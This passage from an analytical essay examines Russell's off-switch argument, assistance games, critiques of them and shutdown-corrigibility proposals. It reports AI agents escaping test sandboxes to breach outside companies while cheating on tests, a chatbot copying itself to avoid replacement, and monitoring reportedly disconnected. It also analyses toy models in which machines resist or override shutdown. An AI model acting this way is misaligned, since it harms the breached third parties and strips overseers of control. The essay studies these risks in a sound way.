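Zador pointed to a larger drawback of killing people, which is that others would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so it would hardly ever be the best plan. If retaliation stops the robot from getting the coffee with probability r, the robot presses only when r is smaller than ε. Zador added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to stop could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell objected that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something "we are trying to avoid". Zador is probably right that killing is seldom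 the best plan, but with the force field he concedes the more important point that people can lose control of a machine that harms nobody.

### Would anyone leave out the safeguards?

LeCun accepted the logic but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared giving machines such objectives to building cars without brakes.

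In the toy problem, a safeguard is easy to add because pressing the button gains the robot only ε, so any penalty larger than ε stops it. With ε at 0.05 and a penalty of 1, pressing is worth 0 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.95. But if the robot can also lock the human out of the kitchen without a penalty, it will, because that is worth 1. The designers can penalize that too, and the dispute is over whether they can list every harmful action before a capable machine finds one they missed. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted they could, and added that commercial pressure would push people to deploy systems before they were safe enough.

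LeCun had other lines of defense:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself. This is true, but by then it has already disabled the human, and some objectives, such as raising a company's profits, are never finished.
- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, as people are to viruses. This helps only if people see the danger in time.
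- A second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. The second machine would need a correct objective too, and Bengio read Russell as worried about exactly this.

LeCun's best answer was that people can correct objectives as problems appear. Societies have always done this with laws and education, and he expected it to be easier with machines, whose objectives we can modify directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this example supported his argument, because Facebook's designers had given the wrong objective to a platform that reached billions of people.

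The Facebook example supports both Russell and LeCun. It shows that competent engineers do give powerful systems bad objectives, and that they can replace them. But Facebook's software could not foresee the change and resist it. A machine that could would have the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent being switched off, since either would make its present objective less likely to be achieved. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement might be over the risk of accidentally building powerful systems whose bad objectives were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell uses the coffee robot to explain how an objective could become un-modifiable.

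Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. At those odds, holding back is worthwhile if the loss from failure would be more than 999 times the gain from success. Two people who agree on the odds could still disagree about whether the loss would be that large relative to the gain.

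### Understanding and caring

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals we gave it without understanding the problems it was causing us. Russell replies that the program might understand those problems perfectly well, but if its objective leaves them out, they are "none of its concern". He cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving.

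*Fetch The Coffee!*, an online response to the debate, offers a better version of Brooks's objection. To a machine built only to carry coffee, the human's button is just "Button A". A general servant has to work out what the request means, including whose coffee to fetch, how much to bring, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be strangely inconsistent for a servant that gets all this right to conclude that killing someone on the way was fine. Designers might therefore get some safeguards without having to add them. Commenters answered that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that it might pursue this by creating beings that make easy requests.

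This objection has aged well, because language models are good at working out what people mean. They don't always act on it, however.

In 2019, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, was trying to prove when instrumental convergence holds, and he thought the debate was "really, really confused". Russell gave an example where seeking power was the best plan, and his opponents gave examples where it wasn't. Turner thought they should have discussed how likely it is, given the real world and the objectives an AI might have, that seeking power is optimal or that a machine learns to seek it.

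Even if seeking power would be optimal, a machine may not learn to do it. Turner later added that reward does not specify a system's goals but sets how strongly each training example changes the system. A network trained with rewards for coffee may therefore not be a planner with coffee as its goal, which weakens the inference from the toy problem to real AI. LeCun's position has the same problem, because a safeguard written into the objective may not end up in the trained system.

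### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, who now chairs the startup AMI Labs, is as critical of today's AI as Russell is, but for different reasons. At Brown University (2026), he said that taking actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn how the world works, plan actions to fulfill an objective, and are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks built-in guardrails would make such systems about as safe as airplanes.

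In Russell's terms, this is the standard model with constraints. A guardrail that rules out plans with bad predicted consequences could well be firmer than training that discourages bad behavior. But people still have to write the guardrails, and the locked kitchen door shows what can happen when they miss something. A system that plans toward an explicit objective is also much more like the coffee robot than a language model is, so Russell's argument would apply to it more directly.

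Bengio has taken a different direction. He told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, he said AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in". If so, a good objective with good guardrails would not be enough, because the system might also be pursuing something else.

LeCun remains unworried. In February he expected AI to surpass human intelligence gradually, over decades, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). In October he said he had no concerns about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Later that month in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI is safer than building jets if proper safety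 standards are in place, and that because progress is gradual, a machine able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly. Gradual progress would give people more chances to correct mistakes. But his comparison with jets assumes proper safety standards, and Russell uses the same comparison to argue for mandatory certification.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a restricted test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and went after the answers, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems, according to Moyo (2026) in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. Anthropic disclosed a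 fourth case in September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. That explanation fits Anthropic's first three cases, in which someone had left internet access open by mistake and the models' instructions described the environment as sealed. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because that environment had no direct internet access and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. All complex software probably has such flaws, and more capable models will find more of them.

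Other researchers doubt how much the incidents show. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the security researcher Franziska Roesner blames complex systems run without standard safeguards, and the computer scientist Noah Smith says that "we don't know enough about the cage". Gary Marcus stresses in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not formed its own goal, though he expects more such incidents.

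That last observation helps Russell's case, because his opponents had said that trouble would require a built-in drive, and here it came from the assigned task. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose to measure what the models could do, which answers LeCun's question about the brakes. His 2019 remark that nobody had a good design for a machine that finds new strategies in the real world is also out of date.

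Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collects several cruder and weaker dismissals, including that the break-in was a marketing stunt and that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. The columnist replies that OpenAI failed to notice for days, that law enforcement got involved, and that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient.

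But the off switch still works. Nolan notes that OpenAI could identify the model responsible and control its access. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, the kind of correction LeCun had in mind. The closest parallel to the coffee robot disabling its off switch is a Reuters report, quoted by Platformer, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters attributes this to one unnamed person.

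The incidents also don't settle whether machines will come to protect themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that a person asked to get coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources. That is true, but people care about many things besides the coffee, and Russell's robot has no other goal. Her real doubt is whether actual AI systems resemble the robot. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve its goals.

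In one well-known experiment, a chatbot copied itself to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine objects that researchers had told it to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters". The experiment is therefore poor evidence of a spontaneous will to live, but it is better evidence for Russell's narrower claim, because the instruction gave the chatbot an overriding goal much like the coffee robot's.

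## Why do critics doubt his alternative, and what does he reply?

Some of Russell's critics agree with him about the danger but doubt his remedy. They have found no mistakes in the theorems about assistance games, but some argue that real machines and people would not meet the theorems' assumptions, and others that nobody could use today's methods to build the kind of machine the theorems describe.

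### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The designers of an assistance game supply the machine's prior, its reward function and its model of how people behave. Researchers call an error in any of these misspecification. More evidence may not correct the error, because the machine uses the faulty part to interpret the evidence.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and gave the machine 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action for either value. If the human orders it to shut down, it treats the order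 as a mistake.

In 5 percent of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1. People lose 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95 percent can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so people would do better without the machine, whatever orders they give.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the designers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it does anything else, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this repair fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct machine shut down too, so people get nothing from it. A reward that exactly compensates the machine for being off fails if the machine can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, such as by using the button's parts for something else. Carey would prefer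 a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

The off-switch theorem still holds despite these objections, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

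Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The writer Scott Alexander explains it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Suppose a machine has wrongly ruled out every human preference except red paperclips and yellow staples, and thinks these two equally likely. We can score its plans from 0 to 1 by its own standard:

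- If it guesses now, it gets 1/2 on average.
- If it shuts down, people run the future and happen to produce some of what it is after. Call this score c.
- If it resists, finds out which of the two people prefer and then makes as much of that as it can, it gets 1, minus the cost of resisting.

The argument for deference compares shutting down with guessing. With a million candidates instead of two, a guess is worth so little that shutting down is better even if c is tiny. Yudkowsky points out that resisting is better than either, unless it has serious drawbacks or c is close to 1. The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to question people, but it can do that without obeying them. Even if it is still uncertain, it will stop learning once further evidence is not worth the trouble, and it can foresee that moment from the start.

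Alexander published replies from both men. Russell answered that the example requires a prior that gives zero probability to what people really want, and that no sensible designer would choose such a prior. Even if the prior excluded people's true preferences, he argued, as long as it included something only 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action too, so the off-switch argument applies to it. Nobody needs to stop the machine from observing if that is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, say by blocking a train track, the machine has a reason to ask.

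Yudkowsky replied that any rule for learning preferences that anyone now knows how to state would arrive at values so far from human ones that maximizing them would destroy everything people care about. He gave no proof. Russell had compared such a rule to an algorithm for square roots, which is far easier to write down than the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule would be simpler than a list of preferences, but said it doesn't help with shutdown, because nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, and a machine with a flawed one would resist.

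Russell's 0.1 percent measures how much people lose, and Carey's example shows that a small error in the code can cause a large loss. Russell would avoid such errors with a prior broad enough to include the truth. Carey objects that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will have to take shortcuts. Nobody has measured how far a learner that uses realistic shortcuts would end up from what people want.

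Alexander didn't side with either Yudkowsky or Russell. He thinks Yudkowsky is right if the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah takes a middle position. He doesn't mind that a machine with a correct model might refuse to be switched off, since good parents would not obey a furious toddler who wished them dead. He also doesn't mind that it would eventually pursue a settled objective, because it would take great care in settling it. With billions of years ahead, it could reasonably spend a thousand years learning one fact that had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the future. But nobody knows how to specify the model correctly, and the margin for error may be narrow. Shah is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how bad the errors would be,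 because people provide plenty of evidence that they don't want to be killed.

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) raises an objection that partly repeats the earlier result about humans who make mistakes. In one example, a robot is 90 percent sure that its user would like a hotel. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking.

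Neth adds that a machine may avoid learning at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic machine could not be certain of doing it. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case might also avoid asking its user questions, because the answers could be misleading. Even a machine that does ask might then ignore the answer. Neth grants that machines might still defer nearly all the time, but argues that a single failure could be irreversible.

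Neth also argues that a prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to get right as the fixed objective it replaces. This overstates the difficulty, because a prior, unlike a fixed objective, can be vague. But the designers' choice of prior affects whether the machine defers, and Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could create priors that favor deference.

### Putting uncertainty into a neural network

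Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games concerns how neural networks are trained, not the theorems. Developers train a network by searching a vast space of possible programs for one that performs well. They check its behavior on the training examples but don't design its reasoning. Many programs would behave identically on those examples. Some might keep track of what people could want and update on evidence, while others might follow habits that happen to give the same answers. Developers have no obvious way to make training select the first kind. Shah says he would be much keener on assistance games if explicit planning or search looked like the route to general-purpose AI.

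In the 2022 exchange, Russell objected that this is a problem for deep learning, not for AI as a whole. Programs such as AlphaZero combine a neural network with old-fashioned search, and their designers know what the search optimizes for. Yudkowsky accepted this for games, where the programmers know the whole environment. He doubted it would carry over to a machine acting in the world, because nobody knows how to point such a search at real paperclips rather than at whatever makes a webcam image look right.

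AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, supports Russell's case up to a point, since it combines a network with explicit search and solves an assistance game far larger than earlier ones. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the network did equally well alone, building 27.3 percent of the house compared with 27.0 percent with the search, which had mattered for training. The network still outputs explicit probabilities for each block of the blueprint, but nothing guarantees that its choices depend on them. So even a system built the way Russell recommends can rely on a learned program of the kind that worries Shah.

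Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model with an assistance game:

1. The user's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state.
2. The hidden goal is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection.
3. A second language model plays the user, who knows the task.
4. A third model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could do this job.

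As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask what the user meant and less to gain by fooling the user. That would be a real improvement on rating single answers. But the uncertainty is in the training exercise, and whether the model acquires it depends, again, on which program the training finds. The simulated user and the judge could also be wrong, and the assistant would then learn to satisfy them.

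Companies already ask for some of the same behavior in writing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. Russell also treats commands as evidence of preferences, but the idea is too common for the similarity to suggest his influence. The Spec describes how models should behave, whereas the off-switch theorem assumes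 a machine that actually reasons about what it doesn't know.

### Are preferences the right target?

In the *Daedalus* essay, Russell concedes that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences. A chess player who loses has made a mistake, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. People also work through layers of goals and subgoals. Someone writing an essay decides to draft the introduction next, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. Russell replies that machines will need a model of how people actually think.

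Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why it is hard to infer what people want from their behavior. The usual model is the noisily rational human from the off-switch game, who picks an option of value U with probability proportional to e^(kU), where a larger k means fewer mistakes. Reversing the signs of both k and U leaves kU unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices. A player who wants to win and usually finds good moves therefore looks exactly like one who wants to lose and usually acts against that wish. Designers can rule out the second reading by assuming that k is positive, which is sensible, but behavior alone can't establish it. Real mistakes are also systematic, which random noise doesn't capture. For example, people dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

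Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and he worries that it might gradually mold people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The basic assistance game assumes that preferences (θ) are fixed at the start, so its theorems don't show that a machine would avoid molding them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) gives the example of an assistant that wins its users' trust until they approve actions they would otherwise have refused, which means the assistant helped to produce their consent.

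Spizzirri's main objection is that a human utility function may not exist. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no single scale can rank every outcome. A machine in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none. The lack of a utility function would undercut the theorems more thoroughly than a bad prior does, because the quantity U that they refer to would not exist.

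Still, Spizzirri calls Russell's design an improvement on a fixed target. And any person or machine that acts has to choose one course of action even when values conflict. Spizzirri would like machines whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them out of reasons and values. Their more practical alternative is for an AI system to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and for the people affected to negotiate those standards. θ could mathematically encode such a standard, but the basic assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the start, and nobody knows in advance what a negotiation will decide. A version for people who don't know their own preferences, which Russell mentions in the essay,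 might fit better.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which Russell co-wrote with Fickinger, Zhuang and others, a robot serves several people. It tries to maximize a combination of everyone's rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so people have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that two housemates demonstrate. One likes 20 degrees and the other 24, so honest demonstrations produce 22. If the first housemate demonstrates 16 instead, the robot chooses 20.

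Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem from voting theory to show how general this is. They consider cases where the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. In those cases, only two kinds of rule that don't involve chance give every person a best strategy regardless of what the others do: rules that allow just two outcomes and rules that let one person decide everything. In a simulation with two people, honesty was the best strategy when their interests overlapped, but misleading the robot worked better when they cared about entirely different things.

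Their partial remedy is to make lying unpleasant. If the first housemate has to sit in a 16-degree room while demonstrating, exaggeration is less attractive. But the off-switch theorem depends on the human and the machine sharing one reward. When several people are involved, someone may press the switch to stop an action that is bad for them but good for the group, so the machine can no longer treat the press as proof that it was about to do harm.

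### Putting obedience first

A rival approach makes obedience to shutdown a goal in its own right, ranked above the task, instead of deriving it from uncertainty. This is also difficult. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. To avoid this, a designer has to find at least one of these conditions that the agent can violate.

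*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a machine with five separate scores. From most to least weight, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first score is +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without asking. The designers cap the value of the task and choose the weights so that no gain on the lower scores can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that such a machine always waits when it can, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes.

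In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, this machine would ask every time. If it could tell the user nothing else, the expected payoff would be 1, compared with 7/4 for the best policy. If it could also report which type of code it had, the user would run the code only in the two good cases, raising the expected payoff to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. How much obedience lowers the payoff therefore depends on how well the machine can tell the user what it knows.

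The design also deals with much of Carey's problem. A wrong sign in the task score would no longer stop the machine from shutting down, as long as the score stayed within its cap. A wrong sign in the deference score would still be disastrous, but designers would have much less to check than a whole theory of human preferences. Nayebi shows that if the errors in the trained scores and planning are small, the chance of a safety failure is correspondingly small. But machine learning usually has difficulty keeping errors small in unfamiliar situations, so Shah's doubt about trained networks applies here too.

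*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec also makes cooperation with human monitoring, correction and shutdown a separate principle. This is closer to Nayebi's approach than to Russell's, although a written principle guarantees much less than a theorem.

An obedient machine can do harm if the people it obeys judge badly. Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, and guarantees benefit only by assuming that people always switch the machine off when its action would be worse than stopping. If a toddler presses the off switch in a self-driving car, Russell's machine can overrule the child, whereas a machine that ranks obedience first would stop unless its designers had told it whose orders to obey.
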